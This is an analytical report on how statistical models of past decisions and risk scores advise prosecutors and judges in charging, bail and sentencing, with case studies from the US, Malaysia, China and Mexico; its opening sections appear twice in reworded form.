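# Models of past charging, bail and sentencing decisions as advice to prosecutors and judges

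## What is a model of past decisions, and what would it mean to stay independent of it?

Some criminal courts and prosecutors consult statistical models based on earlier cases. One kind, the decision model, uses the recorded facts of a new case to predict what a prosecutor or judge would decide. Its makers fit it to records of completed cases, which contain the same kinds of facts along with the decision in each case. Another kind, the risk score, predicts what the defendant will do, such as miss a court date or commit a new offence. In advisory use, a human sees the model's output and then makes the final decision. A common defence of advisory use is that it leaves the judge as independent as before.

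Whether that is true is a question of cause and effect, which researchers have begun to study in working courts. But most of the good evidence is about risk scores, and it does not necessarily apply to models of past decisions.

### Three decisions

Legislatures cannot foresee the circumstances of every crime, so the law leaves officials room for their own judgement. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics, in *The Justice System*, traces this discretion through the whole criminal process. This report is concerned with discretion in charging, bail and sentencing.

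The first decision is charging. After an arrest, the police present their evidence to a prosecutor, who decides whether to file formal charges. If the prosecutor files none, the accused goes free. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service's *The Code for Crown Prosecutors* divides the decision into two stages. The prosecutor first asks whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction, meaning that a reasonable court would be more likely than not to convict. If it does, the prosecutor asks whether the public interest requires a prosecution, considering factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the harm to the victim and the suspect's age and maturity. The prosecutor may therefore decline to charge even when the evidence is strong. If a file records only "charged" or "not charged", a case that collapsed for lack of a witness looks the same as one that a prosecutor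 dropped out of mercy.

Next, at the bail stage, a judge or magistrate decides whether the accused may go home until trial, and on what terms. The terms may be only a promise to return (release on one's own recognizance), conditions such as drug tests, or a sum of money. The traditional purpose of bail is to make sure the person comes back to court, and many American jurisdictions also permit judges to detain people they consider dangerous. Both purposes require a prediction, so bail is a natural use for risk scores. Setting money bail differs from detaining someone, because some people pay and are released.

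At sentencing, the judge (or in some places a jury) chooses a penalty for a convicted offender. The court may hold a hearing on aggravating and mitigating circumstances, and it often has a report from a probation agency. Penalties range from a fine to prison and, in some jurisdictions, death. Some legislatures have set mandatory terms for certain offences, while others leave the judge a wide range. Here the forecast is at most part of the question, because the judge also has to decide what the offender deserves.

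### Predicting the judge, or predicting the defendant

A decision model predicts the human's decision (D), while a risk score predicts what the defendant later does (Y). They are easy to confuse because both can use the same inputs and produce a percentage.

Suppose the judges of one county have seen 100 people with the same record. They detained 80 and released 20, four of whom missed court. A decision model built on these files gives a person with that record an 80% probability of detention. A risk score built on the released defendants gives the same person a 20% probability of missing court. Both figures accurately summarize the same files, but the first makes the person look like a bad risk and the second a fairly good one.

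Neither number is enough to decide what should happen to the next such person. The 80% may reflect sound judgement or local habit. The 20% is incomplete because misconduct on release can be observed only for people whom a judge released, which is known as the problem of selective labels. Nobody knows what the 80 detained people would have done if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that detained defendants do appear in court, because the jail brings them there. A modeller who mistakenly counted those appearances as good behaviour would lower the figure in the example to 4%. If all 80 would have missed court, the true figure would be 84%, and the files alone are compatible with anything between the two.

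Real data show the same divergence in milder form. In the nonviolent cases behind *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69% of defendants on their own recognizance, and 15% of that group missed court. The judges set bail for the other 31%. Of all the defendants given bail, 45% eventually got out and 9% missed court. That 9% is lower than the 15% for defendants released without bail, but it includes in its base the more than half of the group who stayed in jail and could not miss court. Among those who got out, about 20% missed court.

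Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, built true decision models for 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, one for each magistrate. Each model predicted whether the magistrate would grant a personal bond, which lets a defendant leave without paying cash bail. The magistrates refused one in 18,456 of the 22,361 cases, or 82.5%. That share is high partly because the researchers left out cases in which pretrial staff had already found the defendant eligible and the magistrate had agreed without a hearing. A magistrate shown "refused in 82.5% of cases" could easily take it as a judgment on defendants in general, when it describes how the court handled contested cases. No magistrate was shown the figure, because the researchers ran their models on completed cases to audit the magistrates, not to advise them.

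In sentencing, there may be no outcome for a model to predict instead of the judge's decision. In *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), Vincent Chiao proposes an algorithm that predicts what a judge in the same jurisdiction would regard as a proportionate sentence. No later event reveals whether a four-year sentence was proportionate, so past practice is both what the model predicts and the only standard for checking it.

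### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

A judge and a model work from different information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) uses X for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history, and U for facts about the case that a human can observe but the data lack, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo. A third term, ε, covers cues that carry little or no information, including the judge's own fatigue. A risk score predicts the outcome Y from X alone, written f(X), while the judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). The judge's decision, D, depends on that prediction and on aims unrelated to prediction, such as deterrence and retribution.

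Dyevre and Shahvaroughi devised this for risk scores, but it also shows what is peculiar about a decision model. Such a model is a function of X alone, but its target, D, also depends on U, ε and the judge's aims. Its output is roughly the average decision among past defendants with the same X. Suppose two men had identical records, and the judge released the one whose employer came to court to vouch for him and detained the other. The model gives both men a 50% chance of release, and it gives the next man with that record the same figure regardless of who comes to speak for him.

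Unrecorded facts seem to matter in practice. Manchanda and colleagues searched for decisions that no well-performing simple model of a given magistrate could reproduce, then read the hearing records and arrest paperwork for a sample of them. Every decision in the sample involved a data error, charges outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned. A reason found afterwards in the record may not be what drove the decision, so this is not proof, but it is evidence against the idea that such decisions were mere whim.

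Evidence for ε is easy to find too. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (Chen, 2018) collects a good deal of it, including a finding that US district judges round down the days in a sentence when the hearing falls on the defendant's birthday.

The border between U and ε is less clear than the notation suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put demeanour among the irrelevant or weakly informative cues. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) instead uses perceived demeanour as its example of an informative but unrecorded fact, supposing that defendants who seem responsible are more likely both to be released and to return to court. I would not expect one answer to hold for every judge. The answer matters, though, since a judge who sets advice aside because of a defendant's demeanour is either correcting the model or adding an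 error of her own.

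## What is a model of past decisions, and what would it mean to stay independent of it?

Some criminal courts and prosecutors consult statistical models based on past cases. One kind, the decision model, uses the recorded facts of a new case to predict what a prosecutor or judge would decide. Developers fit it to records of completed cases, which include the same kinds of facts and the decision made in each case. Another kind, the risk score, predicts what the defendant will do, such as miss a court date or commit a new offence. In advisory use, a person sees the model's output and then makes the final decision. Defenders of advisory use often argue that it leaves the judge as independent as before.

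Whether that is true is a question of cause and effect, and researchers have begun to study it in working courts. But most of the good evidence is about risk scores, and does not automatically apply to models of past decisions.

### Three decisions

Legislatures cannot foresee the circumstances of every crime, so the law leaves officials room for their own judgement. *The Justice System*, from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, describes this discretion throughout the criminal process. This report deals with its use in charging, bail and sentencing.

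After an arrest, the police present their evidence to a prosecutor, who decides whether to file charges or let the accused go free. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service's *The Code for Crown Prosecutors* divides this decision into two stages. The prosecutor first asks whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction, meaning that a reasonable court would be more likely than not to convict. If it does, the prosecutor asks whether the public interest requires a prosecution, considering factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the harm to the victim and the suspect's age and maturity. Prosecutors therefore sometimes decline to charge even when the evidence is strong. If a file records only "charged" or "not charged", a case that collapsed for lack of a witness looks the same in the data as one that a prosecutor dropped out of mercy.

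At a bail hearing, a judge or magistrate decides whether the accused may go home until trial, and on what terms. The terms may be only a promise to return (release on one's own recognizance), conditions such as drug tests, or a sum of money. The traditional purpose of bail is to make sure the person comes back to court, and many American jurisdictions also permit judges to detain people they consider dangerous. Both purposes require predicting what the accused will do, so bail is an obvious use for risk scores. Setting money bail does not always lead to detention, since some people pay and are released.

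After a conviction, the judge (or in some places a jury) chooses a sentence, which can range from a fine to prison and, in some jurisdictions, death. The court may hear evidence of aggravating and mitigating circumstances, and it often has a report from a probation agency. Some legislatures have set mandatory terms for certain offences, while others leave the judge a wide range. A forecast can inform at most part of this decision, because the judge also has to decide what the offender deserves.

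### Predicting the judge, or predicting the defendant

A decision model predicts the human's decision (D), while a risk score predicts what the defendant later does (Y). They are easy to confuse because both can use the same inputs and produce a percentage.

Suppose 100 people with the same record came before the judges of one county. The judges detained 80 and released 20, and four of those 20 missed court. A decision model fitted to these files gives an 80% probability of detention for someone with that record. A risk score fitted to the released defendants gives a 20% probability of missing court. Both numbers accurately summarize the same files, but a reader would think the person a bad risk from the first and a fairly good risk from the second.

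Neither number is enough to decide what should happen to the next such person. The 80% may reflect sound judgement or local habit. The 20% leaves out the 80 detained people, because nobody knows what they would have done if released. This is the problem of selective labels, in which misconduct on release can be observed only for people who were released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that detained defendants always appear in court, which can mislead a careless modeller. Counting those appearances as good behaviour would lower the figure in the example to 4%. If all 80 would have stayed away, the true figure would be 84%. The files alone are compatible with any figure between the two.

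The nonviolent cases behind *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) show how the gap distorts comparisons. Judges released 69% of defendants on their own recognizance, and 15% of that group missed court. They set bail for the other 31%, and 45% of these defendants eventually got out. About 20% of those who got out missed court, but that was only 9% of everyone given bail, because more than half stayed in jail and could not miss court. The 9% figure therefore makes the bail group look safer than the people released without bail.

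In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) built decision models in the strict sense for 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The models predicted whether a magistrate would grant a personal bond, which lets a defendant leave without paying cash bail. The magistrates refused one in 18,456 of the 22,361 cases, or 82.5%. That share is high partly because the researchers left out cases in which pretrial staff had already found the defendant eligible and the magistrate had agreed without a hearing. A magistrate shown "refused in 82.5% of cases" could easily take it as a judgment about defendants in general, when it describes how the court treated its harder cases. The researchers did not show any such figure to anyone deciding a live case. Their study was an example of audit use, in which researchers run a decision model over completed cases to examine the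 decision-makers.

In sentencing, there may be no outcome for a model to predict instead of past decisions. Vincent Chiao's *Predicting Proportionality* (2018) proposes an algorithm that predicts what sentence a judge in the same jurisdiction would regard as proportionate. No later event shows whether a four-year sentence was proportionate, so past practice is both what the model predicts and the only record anyone can check it against.

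### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

A judge and a model base their predictions on different inputs. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write X for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history, and U for facts about the case that the human can take in but the data lack, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo. A third term, ε, covers cues that carry little or no information and extraneous influences such as the judge's fatigue. A risk score predicts the outcome Y from X alone, as f(X), while the judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). The decision D depends on the judge's prediction and on aims unrelated to prediction, such as retribution.

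Dyevre and Shahvaroughi devised this for risk scores, but it also shows what is distinctive about a decision model. Such a model predicts the decision, D, from X alone, although D also depends on U, ε and the judge's aims. Its output is roughly the average decision among past defendants with the same X. Suppose two men had identical records, and the judge released the one whose employer came to court to vouch for him and detained the other. The model gives both men a 50% chance of detention, and it gives the next man with that record the same figure, whether or not anyone vouches for him.

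Unrecorded facts seem to matter in practice. Manchanda and colleagues searched for decisions that no well-performing simple model of a given magistrate could reproduce, then read the hearing records and probable-cause forms for a sample of them. Every decision in the sample involved a data error, charges outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned. This is evidence that the decisions the models missed were not mere whim, but it is not proof, because a reason found in the record afterwards may not be what drove the decision.

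Evidence for ε is easy to find too. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (Chen, 2018) collects a good deal of it, including a finding that judges round down the number of days in a sentence when they pass it on the defendant's birthday.

The notation makes the border between U and ε look clearer than it is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class demeanour as an irrelevant or weakly informative cue. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) uses perceived demeanour as its example of an unrecorded fact that is informative, on the assumption that defendants who seem responsible are more likely both to be released and to return to court. Demeanour may well be informative when some judges assess it and not when others do. A judge who sets advice aside because of a defendant's manner is therefore either correcting the model or adding an error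 of her own.

### The forms that advice takes

The mildest form of such a model is a statistic about similar cases. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg, 2023) describes Chiao's scheme, in which the judge would enter the relevant facts and receive a summary of how the judiciary had been sentencing similar offenders. The judge could ignore the summary, and Chiao would encourage this in highly unusual cases. The judge would also have to give reasons for the sentence, which would then be added to the data for later predictions.

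A predicted decision is a more specific claim, for example that a judge here would probably impose 18 months. The arithmetic may be the same as for a statistic, and Chiao's summary is in fact a prediction presented as a statistic.

Somebody has to choose the rule that turns a number into a recommendation. The 80% detention figure from the earlier example becomes "detain" if the cut-off is 50% and "release" if it is 90%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of threshold as a normative matter, which data cannot settle. Risk scores can be converted into recommendations in the same way. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula combines three risk scores with other information, such as the jurisdiction's resources, and recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", the local name for release on one's own recognizance.

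Advice can also come as a warning. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some Chinese courts were developing an "abnormal judgment warning" for judgments that differ significantly from those in similar cases, alongside systems that send judges similar judgments for reference. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic control and judicial conformity* (2026), which draws on fieldwork, describes alerts that appear when a draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines; some platforms also propose corrections. Such a warning reaches the judge after she has formed a view, and only if that view differs from past rulings or guidelines. If she knows the system is running, she can also take the absence of a warning as a sign that her judgment is consistent with them.

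### Independence as a counterfactual

For advisory models, independence should be defined causally, as the degree to which a person would have decided the same way if the model's output had been different or absent. Lawyers usually use the word to mean that nobody may pressure the decision-maker. The Crown Prosecution Service requires that prosecutors be free of political interference and of improper or undue pressure from any source. A prosecutor could be free of all such pressure and still do whatever the model suggests.

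*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) provides notation for the second half of that definition. For each case, D(1) is the decision the judge would make if she saw the recommendation, and D(0) is the one she would make without it. If the two are equal, the advice made no difference, but we can observe only one of them in any given case.

Court records show the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the human decision matches the model's recommendation, and the override rate, the share in which it doesn't. Neither measures independence, because a judge who reads the same criminal record the model uses will often reach the decision it recommends, even without seeing the recommendation.

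Suppose a judge agrees with a tool in 70 of 100 cases when she sees its recommendation, and would have agreed in 66 of the same 100 cases without it. The tool's net effect is 4 more agreements, although the 70 may look like heavy reliance. The tool changed at least 4 decisions, but it may have changed more. If seeing the recommendation led her to agree in ten cases where she would have disagreed, and to disagree in six where she would have agreed, the net effect is still 4 but 16 decisions changed. With two possible decisions per case, the maximum is 64 changed decisions, which happens if she switches to agreement in all 34 cases where she would have disagreed and to disagreement in 30 where she would have agreed. An agreement rate of 70% is compatible with 4, 16 or 64 changed decisions.

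In a trial in Dane County, researchers randomised which cases came with a risk score and its recommendation. According to the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 716 of 948 cases (75.5%) when the judge was given it, and in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) when the judge was not. The difference is about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the advice.

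In the same counts, the judge imposed cash bail at nearly the same overall rate with the advice (25.6% of cases) as without it (25.2%), because two differences offset each other. With the advice, the judge imposed cash bail more often where the formula favoured it (52% against 43%) and less often where the formula favoured a signature bond (11% against 15%).

Laboratory researchers have met the same difficulty. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that a person's alignment with a system does not reveal how the advice influenced them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures that influence in two ways. Where participants committed themselves before seeing the advice, it counts how many of those who disagreed with the advice then switched to it. Where they did not, it compares them with a control group and divides the shift towards the advice by the largest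 shift possible. In the example of the 100 cases that is 4 out of 34, or about 12%; the same crude calculation for Dane County gives roughly 19%. The method sets the rate to zero when people move away from the advice, which suits a study of acceptance but would miss judges who are not independent of a recommendation because they react against it.

In a randomised comparison, a judge who has seen the tool's output in some cases may remember its pattern in cases where the output is missing, and then D(0) is no longer the decision of someone who never had the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that this does not happen, and they restrict their analysis to first arrests to make the assumption more credible. Their design also compares decisions made with and without advice, so it does not test what the judge would have done if the recommendation had been the opposite, which matters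 most if the model is wrong.

Complete independence would make a tool pointless. Chiao wants his sentencing model to pull outlying judges towards their colleagues, which it can do only by changing some decisions. In much of the research that Raees and Papangelis review, the goal is therefore for people to follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. For a risk score, the outcome Y shows whether the advice was correct, at least for the people whom judges release. A decision model can correctly predict what most judges would do with a case and still be a poor guide to what a particular judge ought to do, so a judge's move towards its prediction does not show whether her decision got better or worse.

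## Which tools exist, and what are they designed to do?

Judges in the United States, Malaysia and China consult tools built from past sentences. In the Mexican state of Zacatecas, researchers and prosecutors have built a model that ranks open cases, and they plan a randomised trial before any routine use. A checklist for American prosecutors, published in 2019, is only a research proposal. All five leave the final decision to a human. They predict different things, and the Zacatecas model does not predict a charging decision.

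### Sentencing statistics in US federal courts

The simplest of these tools, Judiciary Sentencing Information (JSIN), is an online platform that involves no machine learning. It dates from 2021, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annual Report 2024*. The Commission issues the guidelines that federal judges must consult. These include a table that gives a range of months in prison for each combination of offence seriousness (the "offence level") and criminal history. Judges must calculate the range but do not have to sentence within it.

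JSIN shows how judges sentenced other people in the same cell of the sentencing table. The user chooses the guideline for the main offence (and the drug, in a trafficking case) and clicks on the cell. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* page, the results cover the last five full fiscal years. They show how the sentences compared with the guideline range, what share of offenders went to prison, and the average and median prison terms.

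These figures are simple averages, but they serve the same purpose as a decision model with three inputs, because they summarise what judges decided for people with the same recorded facts. The matching leaves out many other facts, such as the offender's age, work and family. The figures can also be based on very few people, since the Commission withholds them only when fewer than three people in the group went to prison.

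The Commission tells judges to use JSIN only after considering the correctly calculated guideline range and any departures the guidelines allow. It says the averages are not its recommendation and takes no position on how much weight they deserve. A judge who follows the instruction therefore already has one official number in mind when consulting JSIN.

*Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, published by the American law firm Carlton Fields about a month after the launch, argued that JSIN's averages push sentences up. The averages leave out everyone who received only probation, a fine or home confinement, and everyone whose sentence the court reduced for helping prosecutors. They include mandatory minimum sentences, which are poor evidence of how judges use their discretion. For tax evasion at offence level 17 with the lowest criminal history category, JSIN reported a median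 of 18 months. When the firm added the sentences without prison, the median fell to 12 months.

The 18-month figure is accurate only for how long people go to prison once a judge has decided on prison. The U.S. Sentencing Commission says the default figure suits judges who have already made that decision, and it defends the default on the ground that most federal cases end in prison alone. That is true of the caseload as a whole. In the Commission's data for fiscal year 2024, 89.1% of offenders received only prison and 6.9% only probation. But in the tax example, probation was the most common single sentence, at almost 23% of cases. JSIN also displays the share of people who avoided prison, so an attentive judge has some warning.

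The platform now also has an optional filter, "Sentence Length", that adds an average and a median in which probation counts as zero months. This deals with the critics' main complaint if the judge switches it on, though the Commission does not present it as a reply to them. Their other complaints largely still apply. Both sets of averages still exclude people who helped prosecutors. Users can separate out two common mandatory penalties that are added to any other sentence, those for gun crimes and aggravated identity theft, but other mandatory minimums stay in the averages.

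According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annual Report 2025*, people opened JSIN nearly 5,000 times a month in 2025, and its more than 16,000 users include judges, probation officers and lawyers. Anyone can use the platform, so a defence lawyer can run the same query as the judge and bring a fuller set of figures to the hearing, as the Carlton Fields article advises.

### Suggested sentences in Malaysia

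The Malaysian system gives judges a suggested sentence as well as statistics. The judiciary developed it with the company Sarawak Information Systems, and a magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, first used it in February 2020. That account comes from the Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), part of an Oxford University survey of AI in criminal justice. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reported that the system began with two offences, drug possession and rape.

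The developers trained the tool on cases from Sabah and the neighbouring state of Sarawak between 2014 and 2019. It predicts the sentence that courts there used to pass. The company told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2022) that it had removed race from the variables to guard against bias. In a 2020 report, the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, called such measures valuable but said that they did not make the system perfect. It also thought five years of cases a rather limited basis.

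Other personal facts remained. Liew's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* gives a list from the two states' Chief Judge, Abang Iskandar: employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. Counting acquittals is odd, since they are not convictions. The Blavatnik School's list for the later version has prior criminal record in place of past acquittals, and also includes the quantity of drugs.

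Two lawyers described how the system is used in The Star's *Justice backed by AI* (2022). Roger Chin, who practises in Sabah, said that for a 24-year-old accused with two children, the screen might show that 80% of similar cases ended in a fine and imprisonment within a certain range. Simon Siah, from Sarawak, said the magistrate consults the system after the conviction and the plea in mitigation, then looks at the facts again and decides. Unlike a federal judge using JSIN, she need not have worked out a sentence of her own before consulting it.

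Malaysia described the system to the UN human rights office as a "non-binding guideline for judges". The Blavatnik School describes three reported cases, and in two of them the court imposed a heavier sentence than the system suggested. In *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020), a man had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The system suggested 10 months, the magistrate imposed 12 to deter others, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. In a 2021 assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the system suggested a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800. In *Sukerdi bin Damit* (2025), the magistrate imposed the 10 months that the system suggested for 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, and the High Court saw no reason to interfere.

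The system suggested 10 months in both drug cases, although one man had seven times as much of the drug as the other. Both amounts were tiny, and the men may have differed in other ways that the system used. Still, a lawyer arguing for or against the second suggestion would need to know how much the quantity affected it. According to The Star, neither lawyers nor the public had access to the system in 2022. Foong Cheng Leong of the Bar Council wanted the law changed so that the defence could see the recommended sentence before going to court.

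Outside Sabah and Sarawak, the system's status is less clear. The Federal Court's registry announced a phased introduction across Peninsular Malaysia in July 2021. Trials in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam, which covered about 20 types of offence, ended in April 2022, but in June 2022 The Star described the peninsular plans as still in development. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) said that the gradual introduction was continuing. By July 2026, the Blavatnik School reported that courts in several states had begun to use such tools, but it did not say how many or how often.

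The version for peninsular Malaysia bases its recommendations on sentences passed in Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo. If magistrates in Kuala Lumpur follow it, sentencing will become more uniform across the country, but only because they will be sentencing as the Borneo courts do.

### Shanghai's "206" system

China's best-known system started as a check on evidence. Caixin Global's *Could AI Transform China's Legal System?* (2017) described a tool, then being tested in Shanghai's courts, that helped detect gaps and contradictions in the evidence. The city's High People's Court developed it with the technology company iFlyTek. More than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 of the company's staff on legal standards, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China*. Official media said that the system would address three causes of wrong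 decisions: weak or illegal evidence, insufficient examination of evidence, and differences between the officials who handle cases (noise). The system is now in its fourth version and also predicts sentences.

Its core feature today is a search for similar cases. Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, describe a prosecutor who enters the details of a theft and receives similar past cases, a suggestion on whether to detain the suspect, and a likely sentence. The sentence recommendations draw on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. A judge can learn about forgiveness in court, while datasets often lack it, but a model can use it like any other variable once somebody records it.

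For sentencing, the 206 system is a decision model. Its developers trained it on past verdicts, extracting from the case documents the statutory punishment, the "benchmark" punishment, the punishment the court declared, and the circumstances that bear on the sentence.

The detention advice probably rests on a different kind of prediction, a risk score that rates what the suspect may do. Chinese law allows officials to hold a suspect if bail would not prevent certain "social dangers", such as new crimes, flight or interference with witnesses. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes a risk score from the same Shanghai court that rates this danger using 32 indicators. Prosecutors in the city of Yuncheng built a similar one with 60 indicators, each assigned to one of five risk levels, with a set number of points for each level.

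Prosecutors can use a model of judges' decisions to forecast the sentence a judge will pass. In China, prosecutors recommend a sentence to the court, and Guo and Yang say that AI helps to bring these recommendations closer to the judge's final sentence. But the 206 system also gives sentencing recommendations to judges, so a prosecutor's recommendation and the sentence may agree because both officials saw the same figure.

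Prosecutors can also use the forecast in plea negotiations. Wu and Lin report that 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through a procedure in which defendants receive leniency for pleading guilty. A prosecutor may show a defendant the system's prediction of, say, three to five years, and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. The prediction then influences the decision of the defendant, who cannot check it. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that the prosecutor is using it.

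Wu and Lin say Shanghai is expected to use the system in all criminal cases. Courts and prosecutors in Anhui, Guizhou, Henan and several other provinces have adopted similar iFlyTek systems. The Blavatnik School also describes simpler sentencing software. A judge in a drunk-driving case selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and sees the average sentence in similar cases, but may disregard it.

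### Ranking prosecutors' cases

*Guiding Prosecutorial Decisions with an Interpretable Statistical Model* (Lin, Chohlas-Wood and Goel, 2019) describes the clearest example of a model of charging decisions, though the model never advised anyone on whether to charge. Lin, Chohlas-Wood and Goel studied about 30,000 felony arrests in a large American city that they had agreed not to name. Prosecutors there had 48 weekday hours to file charges and usually waited for the police to submit a final summary near the deadline. They eventually dismissed 45% of the cases, often after the person arrested had spent several nights in jail.

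The researchers wanted prosecutors to find those cases sooner, so they built a checklist that estimates the chance of dismissal. Every case starts with 4 points and loses some for each fact that makes a charge more likely. The checklist subtracts 1 point for an assault charge (other than domestic violence), 1 for a drug charge and 2 for a theft charge. It subtracts another 2 if the case has exactly two charges, or another 4 if it has three or more. An arrest for a single assault therefore scores 3, while an arrest for one theft and one drug offence scores −1 and would come lower on the list.

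Lin and colleagues explain this ranking by noting that assault cases often lack the witnesses or physical evidence needed for a conviction, and prosecutors drop them. The checklist does not measure how serious a crime is (assault is usually more serious than theft), so a high score does not mean that the person is harmless.

The checklist did fairly well on later cases for a tool simple enough for a clerk to work out on paper. Given one dismissed case and one charged case, it would rank the dismissed one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 83% for a complex model that also used the text of police reports. Under the proposal, prosecutors with time to spare would review cases from the top of the list about eight hours after booking. If a case looked likely to fail, they would ask the sheriff to release the person that evening. They would still make the formal charging decision once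 the police summary arrived.

Lin and colleagues estimated that five early reviews a day could cut the time that people spent in jail before a dismissal by about 35%. This is a best case, because it assumes that a prosecutor reviewing a case early would release the person whenever she would later have dismissed the case. The researchers also warned that prosecutors who know the ranking might release people at the top of the list too quickly, without examining the facts. Even so, the design limits the effect of a bad prediction. A prosecutor may spend an hour or two on a case wrongly placed near the top, but she can still keep the person in custody, and someone whose case is wrongly placed near the bottom waits as long as before.

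The Zacatecas model also ranks cases for attention, but it predicts how quickly they will be finalised. Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, who describe it in *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (2026), built it with the state prosecutor's office, which had roughly 55,000 investigations left open from earlier years. For each open case in the unit that handles new complaints, the model estimates the probability that the case will be finalised within six months. A case counts as finalised when it leaves the unit, either because prosecutors can do nothing more with it or because they transfer it to another unit. A case can leave quickly for reasons that have little to do with guilt or the public interest.

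The inputs include the number of recent events in the case file, the workload of the lawyer in charge and how often that lawyer closes cases. The strongest single predictor was the number of times in the past year that a transfer between units had restarted the case. In tests on past data, an average of about 74% of the 300 cases at the top of the weekly list finished within six months, compared with about 26% of 300 cases picked at random.

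Each week the model also lists the 1,000 cases least likely to finish. The researchers estimated that the time limit for prosecution had probably passed in almost a third of them. Their data lacked the details needed to calculate this exactly, so they propose using the list to select cases for legal review, after which officials might formally close a case or resume it.

Sobrino and colleagues say that prosecutors keep full discretion over whether and how to act on the lists. They do not want the office to adopt the model routinely until a trial has tested it. Each week for six weeks, they would take the 600 highest-ranked cases, mark a random 300 for priority and leave the rest to the normal workflow, then follow all of them for six months. The trial would compare how many cases were finalised and how fast. That is a fair test of a tool for reducing a backlog, but it would not show whether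 prosecutors decided the cases well, because a case they abandoned early would count as finalised, as would one they investigated properly and passed on.

### The designers' case for advice

The main argument for the sentencing tools is consistency. David Wong, who was Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak when the Malaysian system began, asked why one offender should get a year in prison and another only a fine. "I can assure you it will lead to consistency of sentencing," he said (SoyaCincau, 2020). His successor, Abang Iskandar, told Liew that "the discretion of the judge has never been compromised". Both can be right only if judges freely choose to move towards the recommendation, in which case their sentences still depend partly on the tool. Karen Cheah, then president of the Malaysian Bar, objected in The Star that a consistent sentence is not necessarily a just one.

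Speed is the second attraction. Abang Iskandar said that lawyers on both sides could submit past decisions for the judge to consider. Reading them took at least an hour, he said, while the system needed only a few minutes. Guo and Yang point out that Chinese courts have too few staff for their caseloads, and the Zacatecas office takes in new cases much faster than it closes them. In sentencing, though, reading past decisions is also how a judge would form her own view of what courts usually do. A magistrate who skips that reading loses the means to notice that a recommendation is out of line.

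Supporters also expect the tools to help less experienced officials. Wong said the system made the work easier for magistrates and lower-court judges. Critics suggested that junior judges would rely on it more than on their own judgement. Chin saw nothing wrong with that, because he thought it better than relying on gut feeling or personal bias. His argument is reasonable if the past sentences were sound, but it also implies that the advice will most influence the people least able to spot its mistakes.

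Finally, the designers argue that a human who makes the decision can answer for it. The Malaysian cases offer some support, because the courts disclosed what the system had suggested and anyone can compare it with the sentence. But in their fieldwork in China, Wu and Lin found that the complexity of the 206 system let officials blame the algorithm or its developer when a sentence turned out to be wrong. Giving the judge the final say does not prevent this, and the defence can do little about it without knowing what the system recommended.

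## How does a model learn from past decisions, and how well does it predict them?

To build a decision model, developers turn the records of completed cases into numbers, fit a formula that reproduces the recorded decisions as closely as possible, and test it on cases they set aside. Published models can do clearly better than chance, but they predict routine steps much more accurately than contested ones. Their scores also depend heavily on which cases the developers count.

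### From case files to data

A small early model from New Zealand illustrates the whole procedure. For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand*, Rodger, Lensen and Betkier (2022) collected 302 assault judgments, with sentences from zero to 14.5 years, and tried to predict the number of months in prison. They offered the model as a proof of concept and did not think it was ready for use in court.

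Developers first have to choose which cases to fit a model to, and they may leave out most of them. Manchanda and colleagues began their study of bail in Harris County, Texas, with 531,921 cases and fitted their models to 22,361, or about 4%. They kept only the types of case that can go to a bail hearing, because most people arrested there for a misdemeanour go free soon after booking. They also dropped repeat hearings, decisions that magistrates made on paper, and cases with missing data. Their models therefore describe how magistrates decide at a first hearing, and readers can learn little from them about bail in the county's other cases.

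Each case must then be converted into a list of numbers, known as features. In Harris County these included the defendant's age, the charge, and counts of earlier warrants, pending cases and revoked bonds. Rodger and colleagues instead counted how often each phrase of up to three words occurred in each judgment, and gave extra weight to phrases that appear in few judgments.

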